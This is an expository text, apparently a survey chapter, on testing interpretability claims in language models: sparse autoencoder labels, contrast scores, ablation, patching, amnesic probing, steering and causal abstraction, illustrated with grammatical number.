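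The label's score is the share of correct predictions. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives it as (1/M) Σ 1[ŷ_m = y_m], where y_m indicates whether the entry is active on passage m and ŷ_m is the prediction. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

Looking only at a feature's strongest activations can make it seem more specific than it is, because it may also respond weakly to many unrelated words. An early SAE paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), checked for this by scoring feature labels on randomly chosen text fragments. The scores were significantly lower than on a mix that included the strongest activations, but SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives.

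A high score may not reveal anything about the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 entries from each SAE, then judged which highlighted tokens fitted each label. The AUROC scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. The gap between trained and random weights was larger for the smaller models. Scores were near chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

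A network with random weights has learned nothing about grammatical number, but the same word still produces similar activations each time it occurs. An SAE can therefore find an entry that is active only on "children", and "the word 'children'" is an accurate label for it. Heap and colleagues found signs of this in random networks, where entries tended to respond to one token or a few. In trained models, entries became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. They claim only that average label scores cannot show that SAEs find something of interest in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing. It would be sensible to check that a "plural" feature is active on many different plural nouns, including irregular ones like "men".

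Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. In the version used in their main comparison, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This version reached a label score of 0.87, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. However, its directions could still learn a lot, because a direction can meet this constraint and have a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

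Their stricter versions fixed either the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights at random values. These explained 58% and 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary SAE. With a random encoder, only about 30% of entries had label scores above 0.7. So an ordinary SAE does learn something, but a good label for one entry is weak evidence that it has.

### Contrast scores and small probes

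A researcher who already has a concept in mind doesn't need to label the whole dictionary. She can collect sentences with and without the concept, run the SAE on both sets and rank the entries by how differently they respond. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compare four such scores:

- the difference in an entry's average activity
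- the difference in how often it is active
- a combination that keeps only entries that do well on both
- the mutual information between its activity and the model's behaviour.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a study of models that control robots, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) score each entry by multiplying its *standardised difference* d by the share of samples in which it is active. Here d is the entry's average activity with the concept minus its average without it, divided by the standard deviation.

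A feature with a standardised difference of 2.0 that is active in 90% of samples scores 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8. A feature with a difference of 3.0 that is active in only 30% scores 3.0 × 0.3 = 0.9, so it ranks lower despite its larger difference. The score includes frequency to penalise features that respond strongly to only a few special cases, such as one particular plural noun.

This can also lead to the wrong choice. If only 30% of the sentences have plural subjects, and the researcher counts frequency over all sentences, a perfect plural detector has a frequency of 0.3, and B could be that detector. A would have to be active on at least 86% of the singular sentences to reach 90% overall, so it may be a general "noun" feature that is somewhat more active on plurals. Counting frequency only over sentences with the concept would avoid this problem.

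No score is best everywhere. Liu and colleagues used each of the four to choose features for *steering*, which means adding directions to a model's activations to change its output. On a sentiment task, the percentage of successful outputs was as follows:

| Selection score | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| Difference in average activity | 59.7 | 46.9 |
| Difference in frequency | 47.4 | 47.6 |
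| Both differences | 45.1 | 50.0 |
| Mutual information | 65.6 | 44.4 |

Mutual information gives the best result of the four on Llama and the worst on Gemma, while the combination of both differences gives the worst on Llama and the best on Gemma. Liu and colleagues also took the 100 top-scoring features, swapped half of them for random picks from ranks 50 to 150, and repeated this 32 times. Some of the partly random sets worked better than the original. With 32 attempts, a few could do so by luck, but their second result is less likely to be luck. When they replaced some high-scoring features with others that pointed in similar directions, steering improved in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points. They attribute this to feature splitting, since one fragment of a concept may score highly while another with a similar effect on the output scores poorly.

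Researchers can also train a small probe on a few top-scoring entries and measure how well it predicts the concept. High accuracy from a single entry may not mean that the SAE has isolated the concept. Korznikov and colleagues found that the best single entry reached an accuracy of 0.70 both in an ordinary SAE and in one whose directions stayed at their random starting values, and 0.65 in one with a random encoder. They argue that among tens of thousands of entries, some will match almost any concept by chance.

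### A test with known concepts

These scores would be easier to judge if researchers knew the right answer in advance. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from an artificial grammar and labelled each for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Tense is the closest to grammatical number. They could also control how often two concepts occurred together, for example by adding more positive sentences about science. They trained several kinds of SAE, as well as probes, on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

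For each concept, Mueller and colleagues found the feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly, then averaged these correlations across concepts. Probes did substantially better than SAEs until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. Among the SAEs, the shift variant and TopK did best. SAEs that other researchers had trained on large amounts of ordinary text did about as well as the best ones trained on the artificial sentences, so a general-purpose SAE seems good enough for concepts like these. Mueller and colleagues nevertheless conclude that researchers who know which concept they want should use a supervised method.

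The SAEs separated the four concepts in that most dictionary entries helped to predict only one of them, and all four were easy to recover from the dictionary as a whole. However, each concept was spread across many entries. The accuracy of small probes generally kept improving until they used about ten entries, which is direct evidence of feature splitting.

Mueller and colleagues tested whether these features can be used to change one concept without affecting the others. They set each concept's best-matching feature to five times its maximum activity and used probes on the last layer to measure how every concept shifted. Their *selectivity* score divides the shift in the intended concept by the total shift in the unrelated ones. The average score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the SAE and the correlation in the training data, so the unrelated concepts together shifted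 more than the intended one. Because that total covers several concepts, they may each have shifted less than the intended one.

Each feature affected several concepts on its own, even though its activity tracked only one. These side effects didn't come from features interfering with each other. When the researchers changed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects (R² between 0.98 and 1.00).

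### Input features and output features

An SAE entry can match a concept in the input without influencing that concept in the output, because its encoder weights determine when it is active and a separate decoder direction determines what it adds to the activation. Training connects the two only through the reconstruction error.

The network also handles subject-verb agreement in stages. A feature that helps register whether the subject is singular or plural may be active on every singular subject without directly making any verb more likely. A feature that helps choose the verb form may be active only where a verb is expected next.

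Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turn this distinction into two scores. They begin by comparing a feature's direction with the vectors that the model uses to score the tokens in its vocabulary, and list the 20 tokens that the direction favours most. The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on this list. For the *output score*, they amplify the feature while the model processes a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They take the listed token that now ranks highest and compute

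P = (1 − r/|V|) × p,

where p is the token's probability, r its rank and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without.

They applied both scores to 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores, while features in the last third tended to have the reverse. Very few features scored highly on both. One feature from layer 8 of the smaller model responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it had no visible effect until the model began to repeat "school", as if it were continuing the word "primary". A feature from layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair.

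The output score works well for topics with their own vocabulary, but it's less suited to grammatical number. It measures whether a feature directly promotes the tokens that its direction favours. An attention head has to carry the number of "man" to the verb's position, so the feature that best represents that number at "man" might promote no particular token. Arad and colleagues found that features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, and suggest that these features may play intermediate roles. For such features, researchers would need an output test specific to the concept, such as whether removing the feature makes "wave" more probable than "waves".

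### Selectivity and causal effect

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) ran a test of this more specific kind as part of a five-stage procedure: state the hypothesis, extract features, test their causal effect, check whether the effect holds on different inputs, and try the features as monitors. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 entries on the layer-9 activations at the end of each of 2,000 such prompts, and looked for entries that were active when a given name was the indirect object but not when it was the subject.

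Each of the 16 names had at least one such entry. Munigety then removed the ten most selective entries one at a time (an *ablation*) and measured how this changed the gap between the model's raw scores for the correct name and the other name. The gap started at about 3.7. Removing an entry lowered it by 0.67 on average when the entry's name was the correct answer, and hardly changed it otherwise. With 15 entries removed together, the model was still correct on 98.4% of prompts. The entries therefore contribute to the correct answer, but the model can usually produce it without them.

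The most selective features were often not the ones with the largest effects. Selectivity here is a feature's average activity when its name is the indirect object, divided by its average activity when the name is the subject. Here are six of the ten:

| Name | Selectivity ratio | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
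| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

Across all ten features, the correlation between ratio and effect was −0.56. With so few features, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about 9% of the time, so it is only weak evidence that more selective features generally have smaller effects. Dan's feature, the least selective of the ten, also has a small effect. The extreme ratios are partly an artefact, because a ratio becomes very large whenever the activity in its denominator is close to zero. The study is better evidence that ranking features by selectivity can put one with a small effect at the top.

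Munigety also found that the choice of features depended on the names in the sample. For eight new names, the most active features were three others, not any of the original ten. When the prompts were worded differently ("it was Tom who handed a drink to"), the original features still became active on their own names, but the average effect of removing one fell to 0.42, compared with 0.67 or 0.89 for the original wording (the paper gives both figures). A feature can therefore remain a good detector even when it has less influence on the answer. The SAE was small and its training prompts all came from one template, so larger dictionaries might behave differently.

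### How SAE researchers have replied

Arad and colleagues argue that SAEs have performed badly in comparisons partly because researchers chose the wrong features. They tested this on AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs had done poorly at steering. Its score combines whether the text contains the intended concept, whether it is fluent and whether it follows the instructions. They kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1 and applied them to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model:

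| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, unfiltered, in the new study | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, filtered by output score | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Average difference, as AxBench reported | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that figure compares their filtered features with AxBench's published scores. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the gain is 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Because the benchmark pairs each concept with one feature, filtering out weak features also removes their concepts, so the filtered scores cover fewer concepts than the other methods' scores. Filtering still helped at both layers and needs no labelled examples, but asking the model for the concept in the prompt was far more effective.

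Liu and colleagues provide some independent support. On their sentiment task, most of the SAE-based selections beat both the plain average difference and a probe's direction. But on a task where the prompt contradicts what the model has learned, the plain average difference beat all four SAE selections on Gemma, though it was only slightly ahead once the selections included the neighbouring features.

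*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tries to make the separate dictionary unnecessary. It describes a language model in which only a few neurons are active at a time, so that researchers can label the neurons directly. On 100 randomly chosen neurons, automatic labels scored 0.866, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width and 0.605 for one with the same prediction loss. Because the neurons are part of the model, the candidates don't depend on which SAE researchers train. The label score only measures how well a label predicts when a neuron is active, so researchers still have to test how each neuron affects the output.

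## Testing a candidate by changing it

A probe score or a feature label describes when a state occurs. Researchers test whether a model uses that state by changing it while the model processes a sentence and measuring what happens to the output. The result depends on the replacement value and on how the rest of the network responds, so the same candidate state for grammatical number can pass one test and fail another.

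### Ablation, patching and steering

Suppose the candidate is a direction v, a vector of length 1, and h is the activation at "man" when the model reads "The man with the children". The dot product v·h is the activation's position along v. We can measure the model's choice of verb with a verb score, which is its raw score for "waves" minus its raw score for "wave". A positive verb score means the model scores the singular verb higher.

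An ablation sets the state's component along the direction v to a value that doesn't depend on the subject of the sentence. *Zero ablation* sets it to 0 by replacing the state h with h − (v·h)v. *Mean ablation* sets it to its average over many sentences, and *resampling* sets it to its value in another sentence picked at random.

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling can have very different effects. Suppose singular subjects lie at −1 along v, plural subjects lie at 5, and the two are equally common. Zero ablation puts every subject at 0, mean ablation puts every subject at 2, and resampling gives −1 or 5. Later layers would probably process 0 as singular, because it is close to −1. A researcher who used zero ablation only on singular subjects would see almost no change and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the direction. Pythia-1b's plural detectors, which mark only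 plural subjects, could lead to this mistake.

*Patching*, or an interchange intervention, takes the new value from a chosen second sentence:

1. Run the model on a clean sentence, "The man with the children", and save the activation at "man". Say the verb score is 3.
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence, "The men with the children". The verb score is now −2.
3. Run the corrupted sentence again, but put the saved activation in place of the one at "men" and let the later layers continue. Say the verb score is 1.

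Researchers usually report the normalised effect:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 3/5 = 0.6.

The patch moved the model 60% of the way back to its clean behaviour, a ratio of 0.6. A ratio of 0 means no change and 1 means full restoration, though a patch can also overshoot (above 1) or move the model the wrong way (below 0). The ratio becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupted scores are close together, because its denominator is the difference between them.

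Step 3 replaces the whole activation. To patch only along v, researchers instead add (v·h_clean − v·h_corrupted)v to the corrupted activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) examines what can go wrong with this narrower patch.

Steering replaces the state h with h + αv, where v is the candidate direction. Because the researcher chooses α instead of taking the change from a second sentence, the change can fall outside the range that real subjects produce.

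### Sufficient and necessary

Researchers can patch a state back into a corrupted run or remove it from a clean one. According to Barez and colleagues, removing information tests whether it matters to the model's behaviour, whereas patching tests whether it is sufficient to produce that behaviour. With two components, the tests can give opposite results.

Imagine two attention heads, A and B, that can each carry the subject's number to the verb. In a redundant network, the verb score is 3 if at least one head carries "singular" and −2 if neither does. In a second network, the verb score is 3 only if both heads carry "singular". Here is what happens to the verb score if a researcher tests head A alone, using its value from the plural sentence to remove "singular":

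| Network | Restore A in the corrupted run | Remove A from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | −2 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Both heads are required | −2 → −2 | 3 → −2 |

In the redundant network, A is sufficient but not necessary. A researcher who only removed heads one at a time would conclude that neither A nor B carries number. In the other network, A is necessary but not sufficient, and a researcher who only restored heads one at a time would miss both heads.

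Testing the heads together solves the problem here, but a model with 100 heads has 4,950 pairs to test. Redundancy also occurs in real models, as with the second number-carrying head in Pythia-1b and the features that Munigety removed from GPT-2 small with little effect on its answers. Restoring A is also "sufficient" only in a limited sense, because it works only if all the later layers function normally.

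### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues ran an early test of whether models use the information that probes can read. They deleted a property from BERT's activations and checked whether BERT became worse at predicting words. To delete the property, they trained a linear classifier for it, projected the activations onto the space that this classifier can't read, trained a new classifier on what remained, and repeated this until no classifier did much better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

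Any large change to the activations might hurt predictions, so "Amnesic Probing" also removed as many random directions as it had removed for the concept. In its main comparison, the word to predict was visible in the input, and BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any directions were removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
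|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could detect where phrases start and end in BERT, but deleting that information did not hurt its performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removing a property hurt performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries only in layers before the point where they intervened.

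The top row is weaker evidence than it appears. INLP removed 738 directions to delete grammatical relations, and BERT's activations have only 768 coordinates, so removing random directions did nearly as much damage. When the researchers masked the words, the number of directions to remove was 820, more than there are coordinates. Accuracy then fell to 4.7% whether the directions were random or chosen by INLP, so the masked result is not evidence about grammatical relations.

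In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the top three properties. With INLP, removing random directions now did more damage than removing the property's directions for two of the three. They then tried mean projection and LEACE, which both needed to remove at most 45 directions, whereas INLP needed to remove between 240 and 779. Mean projection removes, for each label, the direction from the average of all the other activations to the average for that label. LEACE provably removes everything that a linear classifier could use to predict the label.

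Removing fine-grained parts of speech reduced BERT's word accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4% with mean projection and to 71.0% with LEACE, while removing 45 random directions left it at about 94%. So BERT does use parts of speech, as Elazar and colleagues had concluded, but most of the drop they measured came from damage to other information. The drop is 23 to 29 points instead of 82 for parts of speech, and 7 to 15 points instead of 87 for grammatical relations.

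Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also split the results by word class. Removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" by 67.6 points but did not lower it on verbs. A researcher who wants to know whether a model uses grammatical number should therefore measure its choice between "wave" and "waves", because an average over all words could hide or exaggerate the effect.

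Lasri and colleagues removed information about grammatical number from BERT and tested verb agreement. Hao and Linzen instead reflected the activations, which is a stronger test than removal because it should cause a specific mistake. Many kinds of damage can make a model worse at choosing verb forms, but few would make it choose the wrong form most of the time.

### Unnatural states, side effects and backup

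In the earlier example, mean ablation put every subject at 2, although real subjects lie only at −1 or 5. The later layers never received such a value during training, so the model's response to it may have little to do with how it normally handles "man". Strong steering has the same problem. Researchers who steer text towards a topic often find that steering harder makes the text mention the topic more but also makes it repetitive. Resampling avoids values along v that real subjects never have, but it can still combine the value from one sentence with the rest of the internal state from another.

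An intervention can also damage information that the researcher didn't mean to change. Harding imagines removing grammatical number from BERT's activations for "The man with the children [MASK] at us". BERT then gives "wave" and "waves" roughly equal probability, as we'd expect if it had been using number. But the intervention has also scrambled the information about which words depend on which, so BERT may have failed because its activations no longer encoded that "man" was the subject.

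Harding's definition of a proper ablation has two conditions to prevent this. Every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers must become less certain about grammatical number, and the probes for every other property must make almost the same predictions as before. Researchers can't check every other property, so they have to choose the ones that could explain the result. For verb agreement, the grammatical structure of the sentence is an obvious choice.

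This problem is separate from correlation in the data. Number and sentence structure could be statistically independent and still share the same coordinates, in which case removing one would damage the other.

Later layers can also hide a real effect. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that some components are inactive until a researcher ablates another component, and then take over part of its work. Later layers can also sometimes recompute the missing information from the words at other positions. If removing a direction at "man" has no effect, the model may normally use that direction but have recovered from its removal. Researchers can test for this by intervening at several layers or by holding the later states at their ablated values.

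### The dispute over patching subspaces

Suppose a component's activation is (1, 0) for singular subjects and (−1, 0) for plural ones. Later layers ignore the first coordinate and add five times the second to the verb score. The model gets the subject's grammatical number from somewhere else, so the verb score is still 3 for the singular sentence and −2 for the plural one.

If we patch the whole activation from the singular sentence into the plural one, the activation changes from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), but the verb score stays at −2. This result is correct because the component plays no role in the choice.

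Now patch only along v = (1, 1)/√2. The singular activation is at 1/√2 along v and the plural one is at −1/√2, a difference of √2. The patched activation is

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1),

and the verb score becomes −2 + 5 = 3. The normalised effect is 1, a perfect result for a direction in a component that the model doesn't use.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The direction v combines a *disconnected* direction, along which activity differs between the two sentences but cannot affect the output, with a *dormant* one, along which activity could affect the output but is normally the same in both sentences. Patching along v uses the difference in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one. MLPs have many disconnected directions. For example, an MLP with 8,192 neurons that writes to 2,048 coordinates has at least 6,144 dimensions of neuron activity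 that don't affect what it writes.

They found a case in a real model on the indirect-object task that Munigety also used. They used gradient descent to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had shown that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found another direction for the same information that passed further tests of its role. They argue that patching the residual stream is less likely to produce the illusion.

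The same mathematics may explain how other researchers changed a fact in a language model by editing layers that didn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of this kind, so the edit could work by activating a dormant pathway.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this characterisation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the definition, so the test may reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, though they credit the examples with advancing the field.

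The disagreement is partly about how to describe the algebra. In the example, patching along (1, 1)/√2 raises the verb score by 5, and patching along (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 5. We could say that the component has no number representation, or that it has two and they cancel out. Makelov and colleagues recognise both descriptions, but they find the second implausible because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would then contain such a pair.

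Whichever description is better, a researcher can test v further by patching the whole component and by patching only along the part of v that later layers can read, which is (0, 1) in the example. Neither patch has an effect here, so v is not a good candidate for the state behind the model's normal choice. But a failed check isn't conclusive, since patching the whole component can also miss a genuine representation if something else in the component cancels it.

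### Making an effect specific

The most common control is to change a random direction instead, as in amnesic probing. This shows whether any change of the same size would have done the same damage. But most random directions don't encode anything in particular, so it's harder to rule out that disturbing any meaningful part of the activation would have had the same effect.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) use a control for this in their June preprint, *The Signs Were Always There*. They select individual coordinates of the residual stream by the sign of their values. For the concept "animals", they take a list of animal words and compare how often a coordinate is positive on those words and on the rest of the vocabulary. A coordinate that is positive on 90% of animal words and 30% of other words scores (1 + 0.9 − 0.3)/2 = 0.8, which is above their threshold of 0.75. The coordinates above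 the threshold form the concept's set. The approach is surprising because most researchers don't expect single coordinates of the residual stream to mean much.

They then flip the signs of the whole set while the model is running, and measure the change in the raw scores of the concept's words. One control flips equally many random coordinates. Another flips a different concept's set, leaving out any coordinates that the two concepts share. Some of the results are:

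| Model | Concept | Its own set | Another concept's set | Random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | Animals | −11.55 | −0.34 | −0.65 |
| Gemma 3-4B | Countries | −24.46 | −1.77 | −1.37 |
| Mistral 7B | Number words | −7.16 | −0.25 | +0.04 |
| Qwen3-32B | Food | −6.12 | −0.02 | −2.08 |

A third control forced the signs towards their expected values. This had much less effect than flipping them away from those values, as it should if the coordinates already have the right signs.

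The effects are less clear-cut than the preprint's summary suggests. Random flips lowered the scores by as much as 4.3 points in the main comparison, although the preprint describes them as doing nothing. For countries in Mistral 7B, random flips lowered the score by 3.94 points, and flipping the concept's own set lowered it by 6.23. Two of the 20 combinations of model and concept showed no effect. The effect also required flipping roughly 200 to 500 of a model's 2,560 to 5,120 coordinates, which is a large change.

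The effect also depended on the layer. In the 64-layer Qwen3-32B, flipping signs had no effect at layer 48 but did at layer 60, although the concept was about equally easy to detect at both. Nalagatla and colleagues suggest that the layers in between recompute the flipped signs from earlier context. Another possibility is that coordinates near the output mainly affect which words the model is about to produce. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures the effect on the concept's own words. The results have not been independently replicated.

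A similar design would work for grammatical number. Researchers could change the candidate direction, a direction for another property such as tense, and a random direction, all by the same amount. If the candidate represents number, changing it should shift the model's output from "waves" to "wave" much more than changing the others does, and it shouldn't shift the output to "waved".

### Why a steering direction may not be the model's variable

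The gradient g of the verb score measures how sensitive the score is to each coordinate of the activation. For small changes, adding αv to the activation changes the score by about α(g·v). Every direction with the same value of g·v therefore has about the same effect, and a 2,048-dimensional space contains infinitely many such directions. Singular and plural subjects don't differ along some of them. Successful steering therefore shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not that the model normally uses it to distinguish "man" from "men".

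Patching adds the missing factor. If Δ is the clean activation minus the corrupted one, patching along v changes the verb score by about

(v·Δ)(g·v).

The first factor measures how far apart the two sentences are along v, which is roughly what a probe relies on. The second measures how strongly v affects the verb, which is what steering relies on. Both are nonzero for a variable that really represents grammatical number, but the dispute over subspaces shows that both can also be nonzero for a direction in a component that contributes nothing overall.

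Nalagatla and colleagues found that detecting a concept and producing it involved almost entirely different coordinates, with a rank correlation of only 0.01 to 0.11 between the two. To make a model write about food, they used a pattern taken from the vectors the model uses to score words about food. Given the prompt "Yesterday I went to the", Gemma wrote about a supermarket with one pattern and a shooting range with another. The method worked in 60 to 77% of trials, but a pattern built from output words would be expected to produce those words whether or not the model also uses it to recognise the concept.

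Joshi and colleagues point to cases in which a probe is highly accurate but steering along its direction doesn't reliably change the model's behaviour. They also cite circuits whose ablation suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts but not reliably on other kinds of input.

### Choosing by what the model can put into words

Instead of asking which states affect a particular task, researchers can look for states that affect what a model is able to *say*. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. (Strictly, it assigns one to each token.) They calculate how a small change at one position would affect the model's final activations at that position and all later ones, and average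 this over 1,000 texts:

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h].

Multiplying J by the vectors the model uses to score words gives the directions. Each direction is a gradient like g, but averaged over many contexts and covering future words as well as the next one. The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to say "spider" from whatever would produce that word in one sentence.

The selected directions also affect answers that depend on the concept without naming it. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. When the researchers swapped the activation's positions along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with a similar unstated step, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

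Researchers also compared lens directions with directions chosen by average differences. They subtracted the average activation for other concepts from the average for one concept, then split the result into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping concepts along it put the new concept in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Most of an average difference can therefore be irrelevant to what the model reports.

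A candidate state that has no effect on one task may still affect another. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" along the lens directions. When asked for the language, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was about equally prominent in the lens in all three tasks, so a state that the model can report may have no effect on a task where it appears relevant.

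The model seems to handle grammar largely without these directions. When it had to continue a passage in the past tense, it chose a suitable word, but "past" never appeared among the top lens words. "Past" did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. Suppressing the ten most active lens directions at each position barely changed the model's judgements of whether sentences are grammatical, but reduced its accuracy on questions with a hidden step to almost zero.

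If grammatical number works like tense, the two selection rules will pick different states for it. Researchers who choose by effect on the verb would find the state that makes the model write "waves" after "The man with the children", while those who choose by verbal report would find the state that makes it answer "singular" when asked about the subject. The second state might not be present when the model is only writing the sentence.

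The lens could also miss a state that the model can report. It has directions only for single tokens, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that exchanging lens directions often failed for number words such as "three". The model may handle small numbers outside the states that it can report, or it may report them from states that don't match the lens directions for those words. The same two explanations would be possible if "plural" didn't appear in the lens at "men".

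## Matching internal states to the variables of a causal model

Swapping an internal state between two sentences shows whether that state affects the verb. To judge whether it has exactly the effect that grammatical number should have, a researcher needs a prediction for every swap. She can get these predictions by writing down an algorithm for the task before looking inside the network. She then searches for states that behave like the algorithm's variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where".

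A short algorithm for subject-verb agreement sets a variable N to the subject's number, then chooses the verb form that matches N. Suppose we run it on "The man with the children" but give N the value it has for "The girls with the dog". N is now plural, so the algorithm outputs "wave" instead of "waves". If some state in a language model corresponds to N, replacing it with the state from the second sentence should also make the model choose "wave". The same should hold for every other pair of sentences.

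### Causal models and causal abstraction

A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write it as M = (V, F), where V contains the variables and F the rules. Run(M) stands for the final values of all the variables. An intervention i replaces one or more rules with constants, which gives a new model M_i. A neural network is also a causal model, in which the activations are the variables and the weights determine the rules.

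Let L be the network and H the algorithm. An *alignment map* τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and a second map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in a chosen set. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Both routes have to end at the same values.

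In the simplest kind of causal abstraction, called *constructive*, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of activations. The groups don't overlap, and some activations may belong to no group. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) propose the general framework of causal abstraction as a foundation for interpretability as a whole.

### A network that compares two pairs

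Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a task from psychology called hierarchical equality. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) also holds within the second. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but pigeons and other primates have not shown that they can, and some psychologists have argued that the task requires a symbolic system rather than a neural network.

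The obvious algorithm has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. It sets B₁ to 1 if A₁ = A₂ and to 0 otherwise, and sets B₂ in the same way from A₃ and A₄. The output C is 1 ("same") if B₁ = B₂ and 0 ("different") otherwise.

The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Its only nonlinear function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0. Multiplying out the weight matrices gives, for the first hidden layer,

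h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃),

for the second,

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), g₃ = h₁ + h₂, g₄ = h₃ + h₄,

and for the output,

y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄).

The network's answer is "same" if y is 0 and "different" if y is positive. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it doesn't, and h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. There are therefore only four cases:

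| First pair | Second pair | g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄ | Sum before the last ReLU | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | same |
| differs | matches | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | different |
| matches | differs | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | different |
| differs | differs | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | same |

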